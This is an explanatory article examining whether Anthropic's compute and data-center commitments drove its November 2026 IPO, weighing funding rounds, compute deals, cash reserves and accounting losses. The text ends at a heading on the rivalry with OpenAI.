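# Anthropic's compute and data-center spending as the motive for its 2026 IPO

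## The March 2026 reports and what followed

In November 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models, held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Its stock began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. In its closing statement a day later, Anthropic (2026) reported about $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares at the same price, or $119.5 billion in all. The public offering alone broke the record of $86.2 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that the rocket company SpaceX had set in June.

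In late March, reporters heard of a possible October listing that might raise more than $60 billion. They discussed the plan alongside Anthropic's spending on data centers and its deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The size of these sums suggests that Anthropic went public because it had to pay for compute, the industry's word for the chips, servers, power and cloud capacity that train and run AI models, but the company could still have had other reasons for raising money from the public and for doing so in 2026.

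### What the March reports contained

The Information's *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter*, published on Thursday, March 26, cited people familiar with the matter who said Anthropic's executives had discussed an IPO as soon as the fourth quarter. Some of them said bankers competing for the work expected it to raise more than $60 billion. That would have put it second to SpaceX, which at the time expected to raise up to $75 billion. Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) is time-stamped 1:05 a.m. UTC on March 27, which was still the evening of March 26 in New York. Bloomberg gave October as the earliest date and described early talks with Wall Street banks. It expected Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley to compete for the main roles.

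Neither the date nor the sum was firm. Bankers who want a company's business have some reason to name a large figure, and The Information noted that nobody would settle the amount until just before the offering. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO* (2026), a payments news site's summary of The Information's story, also reported that Anthropic could change its plans at any time or decide not to go public.

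The reports contain little about motive, and neither mentions compute in its opening. Bloomberg's opening sentence describes Anthropic as racing its rival OpenAI to hold an IPO. The opening paragraphs of The Information's story cover who was talking, when the sale might happen and how much it might raise, but not why Anthropic would hold it.

The PYMNTS summary mentions infrastructure spending only as background. After relaying the IPO news, it recalled Anthropic's February fundraising announcement, in which the company promised to spend the new money on research, product development and "infrastructure expansions". Those plans concerned a private fundraising six weeks earlier, and PYMNTS did not present them as a reason for the IPO. The same article also covers a new Claude feature and Anthropic's lawsuit against a federal ban on its products, so a subject's inclusion there does not show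 that it motivated the IPO. Data-center spending may still have motivated the IPO, but that claim needs support from another source.

The same caution applies to the race with OpenAI. Bloomberg's sentence mentions the race in the reporter's own description of the situation and does not cite any Anthropic executive giving it as a reason.

Anthropic had already begun to prepare before March. Reuters' *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026*, citing an earlier Financial Times report, said that the company had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to get ready for a listing. Reuters mentioned that going public would let Anthropic raise capital more efficiently and pay for bigger acquisitions with publicly traded shares, advantages that almost any company gains from a listing.

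### Why an AI company needs compute

A model such as Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, which are adjusted repeatedly during training until the model gives good answers. Training uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the developer pays for it before the model brings in any revenue. Once the model is on sale, every answer it gives requires more computation on such chips. Unlike ordinary software, which costs very little to supply to one more user, an AI model costs more to run as use grows, so a company that sells more of it needs more compute even if it never trains another model.

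In February, Anthropic (2026) reported run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year (for example, one month's revenue times twelve), of $14 billion. In late May, Anthropic (2026) reported that the figure had passed $47 billion. The company trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It relies on large cloud companies for capacity, and Amazon is its main provider.

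The industry measures capacity on this scale by the electric power the equipment draws, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In its May announcement, Anthropic listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts with Amazon and another five with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, as well as access to chips in SpaceX's data centers. Facilities of this size take a long time to build, so their owners look for commitments, which are signed promises to buy or lease compute in the future.

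### Private rounds, public offerings and loans

What customers pay can cover some of the cost of compute. For the rest, a company can sell part of itself or borrow.

In a private round, a company whose shares do not trade publicly sells new shares to investors it chooses, at a negotiated price. Anthropic did this twice in the first half of 2026. In its Series G round (the letters count a company's rounds), it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The valuation includes the new cash, so the investors received about 8 percent of the company. In Series H, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, giving investors just under 7 percent. Anthropic thus raised more than twice as much money for a smaller share of the company. It does not have to repay the money, but the investors cannot easily sell their shares.

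An IPO is also a sale of shares, but anyone may end up owning them. The company must first describe its finances and risks in a prospectus, known in the United States as Form S-1, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). After the IPO, the shares trade daily at a market price. Employees and early investors can eventually sell their shares on that market, and the company can return to it later to raise more money.

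Going public usually subjects a company to some scrutiny and control by outside shareholders. Anthropic limited that control, so its founders gave up less than founders often do. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, held by a body that the company's seven co-founders own. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect the majority of the board.

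A loan doesn't change who owns a company, but the company must repay it with interest however the business turns out. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's rent for chips at 9 percent interest. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it accrues. If it compounds once a year, each dollar of debt grows to about $1.54 in five years. Broadcom also helps make the chips, so the notes are a form of supplier financing, in which a seller of chips or cloud capacity invests in or lends to its own customer.

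### From the private rounds to the listing

Anthropic announced its Series G on February 12, six weeks before the March reports, and its Series H on May 28. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC, which lets the regulator review the document before the public sees it. The company said this gave it "the option to go public" and named no price, size or date. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) said that Anthropic might now reach the stock market before OpenAI.

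In mid-July Anthropic was still targeting October and was arranging meetings with prospective investors, according to a CNBC report relayed by Quartz (2026). In early September a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026), put the start of marketing in mid-October at the earliest and the listing just days before the US midterm elections. Two weeks later the plan had moved to November. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *Anthropic计划将IPO推迟至11月，上市估值约2万亿美元* (2026) that some of Anthropic's advisers thought the extra weeks would let the company present its third-quarter results and so prove its competitive position. By then investors expected Anthropic to raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

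Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, still without a price or a number of shares. An amendment on November 2 added the third-quarter results, which fell slightly short of what the advisers had hoped for. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that growth had slowed and operating costs again exceeded revenue. On November 6, Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) reported that four people familiar with investor discussions had described doubts that the company could list that month.

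On November 10 Anthropic (2026) began its roadshow, the round of meetings at which a company and its banks present an offering to investors, and filed a second amendment that proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeated those terms on November 17. The next day Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares to 980 million. Trading began on November 19 and the sale closed on November 20.

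On November 17 the terms were still 825 million shares, which at the middle of the price range would have raised about $61 billion, almost exactly what the bankers had predicted in March. A day later the offering was worth about $81 billion, and the banks then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic's compute bill is unlikely to have grown by a third in a day, so the simplest explanation is that the company found out how much investors were willing to buy and sold it to them. Anthropic may still have had a use for the extra money, but it is hard to treat the final sum as a measure of what the company needed.

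### What would count as evidence of a motive

Outsiders cannot observe a company's motive, and its leaders may have several at once. It helps to ask whether Anthropic would have gone public in 2026 if its compute bill had been much smaller. Evidence can come from the reasons Anthropic gave, what it does with the money, the timing of the sale, and the alternatives it had.

Anthropic's own statements are the most direct evidence, although companies write such statements with investors in mind. The June announcement gives no reason, but securities rules keep such notices short, so the omission means little. The announcements of the private rounds give more detail. In May Anthropic said the Series H money would go toward safety research, more compute to meet demand, and the growth of its products and partnerships. This is good evidence that Anthropic wanted money for compute that spring, but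 it doesn't explain why the next large sum should have come from the public.

Anthropic's use of the IPO proceeds is hard to interpret as evidence of its motive, because cash is interchangeable. If the company spends the proceeds on chips, it can spend other revenue on salaries, and vice versa. A company that spends most of its money on compute will also spend most of any new money on compute, whatever its reasons for raising it. Stronger evidence would be payments that Anthropic could not have made, or capacity that it could not have ordered, without the sale. Money that goes to existing shareholders buys no compute. In the public offering they sold only about 2 percent of the shares, though the listing also opened a market for the rest of their holdings.

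If compute spending forced Anthropic to list, the listing should fall close to the dates of large payments. The postponement in September is weak evidence against this, since a company that is running out of cash does not usually wait for its next quarterly results. But the delay lasted only weeks, and Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May. Anthropic hired its IPO lawyers before the March reports, but it dated its agreements with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX to the weeks before May 28. The agreements can explain the start of IPO preparations only if Anthropic's executives already expected them, which they may well have, since contracts of this size take a long time to negotiate.

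Whether Anthropic had other ways to raise the money probably matters most. If it could have raised the same amount privately on similar terms, its need for compute explains why it wanted the money but not why it went public. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 without listing its shares, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, slightly more than Anthropic's public and private sales raised together in November. One such deal does not prove that investors would have done the same for Anthropic, particularly so soon after Series H. If private investors, suppliers and lenders were close to their limits by the autumn, the link between compute and the IPO is much stronger, because only the stock market would still have had enough money.

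## The view that compute costs outgrew private money

One explanation of the IPO is that Anthropic needed more money than private investors could provide. The cost of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, multiplies from year to year, and developers have to sign contracts for chips and data centers before customers pay for the models that will run on them. Private investors can cover these costs for a few rounds, but each round has to be larger than the last, and eventually only the stock market has enough money. If all of this is true, a company like Anthropic has to go public at some point, and its compute costs determine when.

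### What Anthropic's leaders said

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, came closer than anyone else at the company to stating this view in public. She spoke at the Bloomberg Tech conference in San Francisco on June 4, 2026, three days after Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft prospectus. According to the CEOInterviews transcript *Daniela Amodei on AI capital requirements*, she called training AI models "a very capital intensive business" and said Anthropic had been open about that from its first day. She said developers face a large upfront cost both for training and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. She guessed that frontier companies would need access to capital over time, and said "the public market is very well suited to that".

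The headline of PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026) is stronger than Amodei's remarks. She offered a guess about a group of companies over an unspecified period. She did not say that private investors had turned Anthropic down or that it faced a bill it could not pay, and she could have considered the stock market well suited to funding AI training even if Anthropic had years of private funding ahead. She also had a legal reason to discuss the industry rather than Anthropic's finances, because US securities law restricts how a company may promote its shares between filing and selling them. She declined to comment when an interviewer asked whether Anthropic was racing to be the first AI company to list, which leaves open whether she had other reasons for the IPO in mind.

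In their letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders defended investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) put that phrase in the headline beside losses of more than $80 billion. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the October prospectus, attributed $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 to convertible notes. These notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules count that as a loss even though no cash leaves the company, so most of the net loss did not come from spending on chips. The operating loss for the half was $693 million, so most of the spending the founders were defending was still to come, under contracts for later years.

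The letter is good evidence that the founders expected new shareholders to worry about the scale of the spending. Anthropic also gave "Approach to compute" its own chapter in the roadshow video on its IPO website. But the founders would have had to defend the spending to new shareholders whatever the reason for the IPO. Their defense explains why they wanted so much compute, but it does not by itself show that Anthropic went public to pay for it.

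### How fast the cost grows

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost rises tenfold in a little over two and a half years. The estimate covers only each model's final training run, and it includes only the share of the chips' cost that matches the part of their working life used in that run. It leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of serving customers, so a developer's total compute bill is much larger than the cost of its latest training run and can grow at a different rate.

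Anthropic's total compute bill has grown faster than Epoch AI's figure. Parekh reported that compute and infrastructure cost the company about $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue in those quarters was $376 million and $11.6 billion, so the bill rose from about $0.9 billion to about $5.6 billion. It grew nearly sixfold in five quarters, or roughly fourfold a year. Parekh also reported a year-on-year increase of 300 percent for the second quarter, which is the same rate.

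| Yearly growth in compute costs | Second quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2027, if growth continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times (Epoch AI's estimate for training runs) | $5.6 billion | about $13 billion |
| 4 times (Anthropic's recent rate) | $5.6 billion | about $22 billion |

The higher figure amounts to almost $90 billion a year. It gives an idea of the sums executives might have had in mind when they discussed an IPO, but it is not a forecast, since a company's costs cannot quadruple every year for long and Anthropic could slow its spending if money ran short. Still, a company that expects its largest cost to double or quadruple within a year has to plan its funding around the higher cost.

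The growing compute bill covers both running Claude for customers and training new models. Customers pay for Claude's answers at about the time they use them, so that part of the bill brings in its own revenue. Training brings in no revenue while it is under way, and may bring in little later if a competitor releases a better model. Companies usually fund such risky projects with equity, which they do not have to repay if the project fails, so the case for outside money is strongest for training and research. Parekh's figures do not separate the two kinds of compute. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 1,368 percent over the same year, faster than its compute costs, so some of the rise in the bill must have come from success in selling Claude.

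### Signing contracts ahead of revenue

Fast growth matters more because Anthropic cannot buy compute by the day on a large scale, as its customers can buy access to Claude. A data center needs land, a grid connection or its own power plant, cooling equipment and chips, and chipmakers sell much of their output in advance. The firms that build these sites usually borrow the money, and lenders want a tenant who has promised to pay rent for years.

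A developer therefore has to order for the demand it expects when the capacity opens. If its needs grow fourfold a year and the capacity takes 18 months to arrive, it has to order about eight times what it uses today. If they grow 2.4 times a year, it has to order a little under four times as much. Small errors in the expected growth rate cause large errors in the order. A company that orders too little has to turn customers away or train smaller models than its competitors, and ordering too much leaves it owing rent on chips it cannot use. According to CEOInterviews' summary, Amodei described Anthropic's policy as planning for the best outcome without committing to more compute than it could productively use.

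The wait for new capacity is sometimes shorter than this argument suggests. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion data-center plan in November 2025, it expected sites to start operating throughout 2026, so the first were at most about a year away. The obligation to pay lasts longer. Anthropic's leases for Google chips through Broadcom, for instance, run for five years, according to Parekh. A company can start earning money from a data center soon after it opens and still not know whether it will earn enough to cover the payments in the fourth or fifth year of the lease.

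This is one reply to the objection that Anthropic did not need cash right away. A landlord or chip supplier signing a five-year contract cares about the customer's finances for all five years, and a customer with a large reserve and a way to raise more is safer than one that depends on its next private round. A large reserve can therefore secure capacity well before the company spends it, which would explain why a company might raise money before its bills are due. The reply is plausible, but it would be more convincing with evidence that a supplier refused to sign, or demanded worse terms, because Anthropic was private. Anthropic had signed several very large agreements as a private company by March 2026, so private ownership had not kept it out of the market.

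### Private investors and the stock market

The argument also depends on a limit to private money. Anthropic said that its $30 billion Series G included part of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia, two of its suppliers, had promised in November. Investors who were not suppliers therefore put in less than $30 billion.

Rounds of this size probably become harder to repeat. A private fund has a fixed pool of money and usually limits how much of it can go into one company. As Anthropic's valuation rose, its earlier investors' stakes took up more of their portfolios, which made them less able to buy more. At a valuation of close to $1 trillion, 1% of the company costs almost $10 billion, and few institutions can invest that much without a public market to sell into later.

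The pace of fundraising in 2026 gives this view some support. According to Parekh, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total by the end of June, $110.8 billion of it in the previous six months. At that pace, it would raise more than $220 billion in a full year, and it is reasonable to doubt that private investors would supply that much every year. But the jump in size from Series G to Series H weakens the case, because private funding was still growing quickly when Anthropic filed. Anthropic may have been near the limit of what private investors would supply, but these rounds do not show that it had reached that limit.

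Public markets can draw on money that rarely reaches private companies, such as household savings and the index funds that hold shares in most large listed firms. A listed company can also return to the market for more, and its published accounts help bond investors judge whether to lend. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google, a listed rival, had just announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout, and treated the plan as a threat to Anthropic's lead. The example somewhat overstates the benefit of listing, because Google also has a long record of large profits, which listing would not give Anthropic.

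Public markets are also not clearly the largest source of equity for a single sale. OpenAI raised more privately in March than SpaceX did in its record-breaking IPO three months later. The view is stronger for repeated sales, because a listed company can offer new shares to anyone, while a private one has to persuade a limited group of investors to buy again.

### The deals known in March 2026

Four large compute arrangements were already public when reporters learned of the IPO plans. In some, Anthropic agreed to buy compute; in others, a partner agreed to invest in Anthropic; and the agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia included both. Press coverage often combined the purchases and investments into one total. The companies' own announcements described the arrangements as follows.

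| Arrangement | What Anthropic gets or buys | What the partner invests in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google chip agreement, October 2025 | Up to one million of Google's TPU chips, worth tens of billions of dollars | Nothing new, though Google already owned a stake |
| Amazon's Project Rainier, in operation from October 2025 | Use of a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, with no published price | Nothing new, though Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024 |
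| Fluidstack data centers, November 2025 | $50 billion of data centers in Texas, New York and elsewhere | Nothing |
| Microsoft and Nvidia agreement, November 2025 | $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the Fluidstack plan as the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. Fluidstack is a UK-based data-center developer, and Anthropic said the new sites would be custom-built for its workloads. Constellation Research's *Anthropic to spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure via Fluidstack partnership* interpreted the plan as a decision that Anthropic needed its own infrastructure as well as rented capacity. A company that builds its own data centers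 can fit them to its models and may pay less per unit of computing, but it also carries more of the risk if demand falls short.

Anthropic said the plan was this large because business demand for Claude was growing and because it wanted to keep its research at the frontier. At the time it had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number of accounts worth over $100,000 a year had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months. Those reasons match Amodei's later remarks about inference and training. The announcement came about four months before the reports of an IPO, which fits the idea that the spending came first and Anthropic then looked for money. But Anthropic also promised to look for "cost-effective, capital-efficient approaches" to reaching this scale, so it had not decided to pay for everything with shareholders' cash.

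Anthropic's arrangement with Microsoft and Nvidia is partly circular. Both companies invest in Anthropic, which pays Microsoft for cloud capacity, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia to supply it. If they invest the full $15 billion, that will equal half of Anthropic's $30 billion Azure purchase. Adding the two figures to get a "$45 billion deal" mixes a cost with a source of funds.

Project Rainier is hard to include in any estimate of what Anthropic owed, because Amazon built the cluster and the companies did not publish what Anthropic pays to use it. It would be wrong to count Amazon's construction spending as Anthropic's debt, or its investment in Anthropic as a payment for chips. The Google agreement has only a rough size. Only the Fluidstack plan and the Azure purchase have a firm published price.

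### The March arithmetic

Those two deals add up to $80 billion. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion in its Series G, so it seems to have been $50 billion short. Bankers expected an IPO to raise $60 billion, which is close enough to the shortfall that Anthropic might appear to have planned the IPO to cover it.

The comparison is between one fundraising round and several years of spending. Anthropic did not say over how many years it would spend the $50 billion, and the announcement of the Azure purchase gave no period either, so any yearly figure requires an assumption. If Anthropic paid for both evenly over five years, they would cost $16 billion a year, and Series G alone would cover almost two years of payments. Over three years, they would cost about $27 billion a year, and Series G would last a little over 13 months. On the five-year schedule, a private round of the same size roughly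 every two years would have paid for both deals without any customer revenue. Anthropic raised its next private round three and a half months after Series G.

Even the whole $80 billion was not clearly too much to raise privately. If investors had supplied it all in February at Series G's pre-money valuation of $350 billion, they would have received about 19 percent of the company. That is a large stake to sell at once, and it is far from certain that enough buyers existed. But existing shareholders would have kept most of the company, so the sum was not impossibly large relative to Anthropic's value.

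Payments may not have fallen evenly, which helps the opposing case. Anthropic expected the Fluidstack sites to begin operating during 2026, and someone has to pay for chips and construction before a site can open. If Anthropic paid the whole $50 billion within two years and spread the Azure purchase over five, the two would cost $31 billion a year at first, and Series G would have covered just under a year. If the Google agreement added another $50 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the three deals would total $130 billion, or $26 billion a year spread evenly over five years. Series G would cover about 14 months of that, and Anthropic would still have to pay for Amazon's chips and its staff.

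Anthropic's need for cash also depends on who paid for construction. If Anthropic rented finished sites from Fluidstack, then Fluidstack and its lenders would bear the early peak in spending, and Anthropic would pay over the life of the leases. Its later contracts suggest that it preferred to rent. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the October 26 prospectus listed $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. Renting tends to cost more in total, but the payments come later, when revenue may be higher, so it would have made an urgent shortage of cash in 2026 less likely.

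Revenue would also have paid part of the bill. Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February was $14 billion, nearly as much as the $16 billion a year that the Fluidstack and Azure deals would cost over five years. Not all of that revenue was available for the deals, because the company also had to pay for other compute and thousands of employees. But leaving revenue out means wrongly assuming that investors had to pay for everything.

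The IPO's expected size also fits poorly with the idea that it was meant to fill a gap left by these deals. With $60 billion from the public on top of Series G, Anthropic would have had $90 billion, more than the combined price of the Fluidstack plan and the Azure purchase, even without further revenue from customers. Either Anthropic's executives expected to order much more compute than they had announced, or they also wanted the money for something else.

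Anthropic went on to order far more compute, which is the best support for the view. Published totals vary with the date of the document and what each writer counted. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, quoted a Reuters report on a September draft that put Anthropic's cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations at $518 billion. Parekh counted about $800 billion of compute commitments in the October 26 filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave about the same total and added that the company would need more. Even spread over ten years, $800 billion would be $80 billion a year, which equals the full price of the Fluidstack and Azure deals combined. Anthropic could probably have paid for the deals reporters knew about in March with private money and revenue, so if compute led the company to go public, the reason was the much larger orders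 its executives expected to sign next.

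## The view that Anthropic already had enough cash

Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus in October, and that its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at about $3.9 billion. On these figures, Anthropic could have paid every bill then due without selling shares to the public. If that is right, compute spending did not force the company to list in November, regardless of how much it had ordered for later years.

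### What the $131 billion was

Mowshowitz wrote on October 28, but the balance is from June 30, the last day covered by the accounts in that version of the prospectus. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, divided it into $112.4 billion of cash and $19.3 billion of short-term investments, which are usually securities that can be sold quickly, such as Treasury bills. Apart from banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

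Anthropic had about $9.4 billion less on hand than it had raised, which is roughly how much of its investors' money it had used since its founding, on top of what customers paid. Its total spending was far higher. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported operating expenses of about $17 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, but revenue covered almost all of them.

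Most of Anthropic's June balance came from the $110.8 billion it raised in the first half of the year, much of that in the Series H round in late May. It therefore had far less in March, when its executives were discussing an IPO. Subtracting the new money and the positive cash flow from the June balance leaves about $17 billion, so Anthropic probably began the year with at least that much. Series G would have brought the balance to about $50 billion by March. That was still enough for more than a year and a half of spending at the first-quarter rate, even with no revenue.

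After Series H, the research firm Forrester went further, describing Anthropic as having "more money than it can spend" in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, a June commentary for companies that buy AI. Forrester made the remark in passing and gave no calculation, but the accounts give it some support. The June balance exceeded the combined price of the Fluidstack data centers and the Azure purchase by about $50 billion. It would also have covered all of Anthropic's operating expenses for almost four years at the first-half rate, again with no revenue.

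According to Franzen, Anthropic also disclosed that it had at times wanted more compute than cloud providers would supply. This suggests that capacity limited the company more than money did, although some providers may have held back because they doubted that such a young customer could keep paying for years.

Forrester's remark was soon out of date. Figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) imply operating expenses of about $17.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the whole first half. At that rate, the June cash balance would last less than two years without revenue. The expenses included $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic could therefore use its cash to buy compute at short notice, but only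 at a high price.

### Why cash came in while the company made a loss

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the same six months in which its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash. Some of its costs used no cash, including shares paid to employees and some charitable contributions. Excluding those two items, Franzen reported, Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion.

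That leaves about $2.3 billion to explain. Anthropic attributed the improvement in cash flow partly to the timing of payments from customers and to vendors. If a company receives a chip supplier's invoice in June and pays it in July, its cash flow looks better in the first half and worse in the second. Operating cash flow also normally excludes purchases of long-lived equipment. The $3.9 billion shows that running the business was not draining the reserve, but Mowshowitz listed it under the heading that Anthropic "is profitable", which is too strong.

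Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, thought AI companies should be going public with big losses because they need so much capital, and was struck that Anthropic had a positive operating margin. He joked that the second-quarter profit was a mistake, since the company had meant to grow faster, and that the third-quarter results corrected it. The joke has a serious basis, because a company that cannot get all the compute it wants does not have to pay for it yet. A good quarter for cash may therefore come just before a much larger bill.

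### How a rising valuation produced an $80.7 billion loss

Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half was a noncash accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose a small company borrows $100 from an investor, who may exchange the note for ten shares. The shares are worth $10 each at the time, so the note is worth $100. Over the next six months the company takes in $30 from customers and spends $32, all in cash, and its share price rises to $50.

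| | Start of the half | End of the half |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $10 | $50 |
| Value of the note (ten shares) | $100 | $500 |
| Cash | $100 | $98 |

The company made an operating loss of $2. It must also record a $400 loss because the note it owes is now worth $500 instead of $100. Its net loss is $402, but its cash fell by only $2. If the investor converts the note, the company issues ten new shares and the $500 liability disappears without any payment. The other shareholders bear a cost, since they gave up shares now worth $500 for $100, but this does not reduce the amount the company can spend on chips.

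Besides the $72.4 billion charge on the notes, Dina attributed $8.8 billion of Anthropic's loss to agreements under which Google and Amazon would buy notes, and Franzen called a charge of almost the same size noncash. These charges and the operating loss total slightly more than $80.7 billion, so other income must have offset a little over $1 billion.

The net loss had also exceeded the operating loss a year earlier, by a smaller amount. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026), a Reuters report based on a draft of the prospectus, put the net loss for the first half of 2025 at $13 billion. Franzen put the operating loss for that period at $2.14 billion.

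A company may still have to repay convertible notes in cash. If the invented company's shares fell to $5, the investor's ten shares would be worth only $50, so the investor would rather have the $100 back. Lenders therefore tend to want cash when a company's value has collapsed, which is also when it has the most trouble selling new shares. This was a remote danger for Anthropic in October, and Mowshowitz regarded its notes as "already de facto converted".

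### Bills that were not yet due

Anthropic's June balance would cover about 15 percent of its purchase commitments and leases. According to Rijo, the amended prospectus of November 2 put these at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure and spread over about two decades. Franzen described a single equipment lease whose rent, about $125.2 billion over five years before interest, would use up almost the whole balance.

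Anthropic expected to pay for most of this from revenue rather than savings. Williams thought the company could easily meet its commitments if revenue kept growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its products was nearly saturated. The size of the reserve matters mainly in the second case.

Anthropic's contracts make a slowdown more dangerous than it would be for an ordinary software company. Franzen reported that customers who pay by usage supplied 80 percent of first-half revenue, and many of them, unlike Anthropic, had made no long-term commitment. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could also default on other agreements and lose access to compute it needs. Nor could it easily save money by pausing work on new models. Models less than six months old brought in 80 percent of third-quarter revenue, according to an analyst at the data firm PitchBook whose interview EconoTimes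 summarized in *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026).

For this reason, a company in Anthropic's position needs enough cash for a bad few years. If, for illustration, its payments exceeded its revenue by $40 billion a year, the June balance would last a little over three years, and the $119.5 billion that Anthropic raised in November would extend that to a little over six. The extra three years could give the company time to find new customers or renegotiate its leases, and would be worth paying for even if the bad years never came.

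The day after the listing, Phillips (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that shareholders would watch whether Anthropic could become a business that does not need "constant capital infusions from investors and vendors". In June, Anthropic still had most of the money from those infusions in its accounts, so it had not yet needed it to run the business. His description fits the later years of Anthropic's contracts better than the first half of 2026.

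### Raising money before it is needed

If Anthropic had waited for a bad year to sell shares, investors disappointed by its growth would have paid less for them, or might have refused to invest at all. Raising $100 billion requires selling 5 percent of a company valued at $2 trillion, but 20 percent of one valued at $500 billion, with both valuations including the new money.

Raising money early also has a cost, because if the company's value later doubled to $4 trillion, it could raise the same $100 billion by selling only 2.5 percent of itself. Selling early is a little like buying insurance, because the existing shareholders give up part of a good outcome to avoid having to sell in a bad one.

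Anthropic's expected valuation fell quickly enough in the autumn to make this a practical concern. In September, investors expected the listing to value the company at about $2 trillion. By mid-October, after its latest financial disclosures, some were considering about $1.5 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg. At the lower value, raising $100 billion would require selling nearly 7 percent of the company instead of 5. Hobart noted that AI-related shares had been falling, and *Anthropic's IPO Can't Wait Forever* (Dotan, Hillier and Renbarger, 2026) described the markets on October 2 as increasingly uncertain.

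But Anthropic had already raised money early in Series H and could have stopped there. Calling the IPO a precaution doesn't explain why the company needed a second precaution so soon. The best explanation is that its commitments kept growing. According to Rijo, its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion in the October 26 filing to about $121.3 billion in the amendment a week later.

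The reserve also let Anthropic wait for a better market. In June, Anthropic (2026) said the offering would "depend on market conditions and other factors". This wording is standard, but it would be an odd position for a company with a bill it could not pay. Anthropic went ahead in an uncertain autumn, which suggests that its executives either feared worse conditions later or saw some other advantage in listing soon.

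Anthropic could have plenty of cash and still want an IPO to pay for compute. Daniela Amodei's June remarks about training costs, reported by PYMNTS, came a week after Anthropic announced its Series H, so she is very unlikely to have meant that the company was about to run out of money.

Anthropic's expenses other than compute were too small to explain why it would want so much more money. Personnel cost it $3.15 billion in the first half, so the June balance alone could have covered its staff for about 20 years at that rate. Forrester expected Anthropic to buy other companies after the IPO, and large acquisitions could use up a lot of cash. Apart from acquisitions, compute is the only cost large enough to call for another $119.5 billion. The large reserve rules out an emergency in November, but it also makes the new money harder to explain without compute, unless Anthropic went public mainly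 for another reason.

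## The view that rivalry, timing and the wish to sell shares mattered more

Besides raising cash, a listing can put a company ahead of a rival, let it sell shares while investors are eager, give employees and early backers a market for their shares, and provide stock that other companies will accept as payment. Any of these benefits could have led Anthropic to go public in 2026 even if it already had the money for its chips.

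### The race with OpenAI

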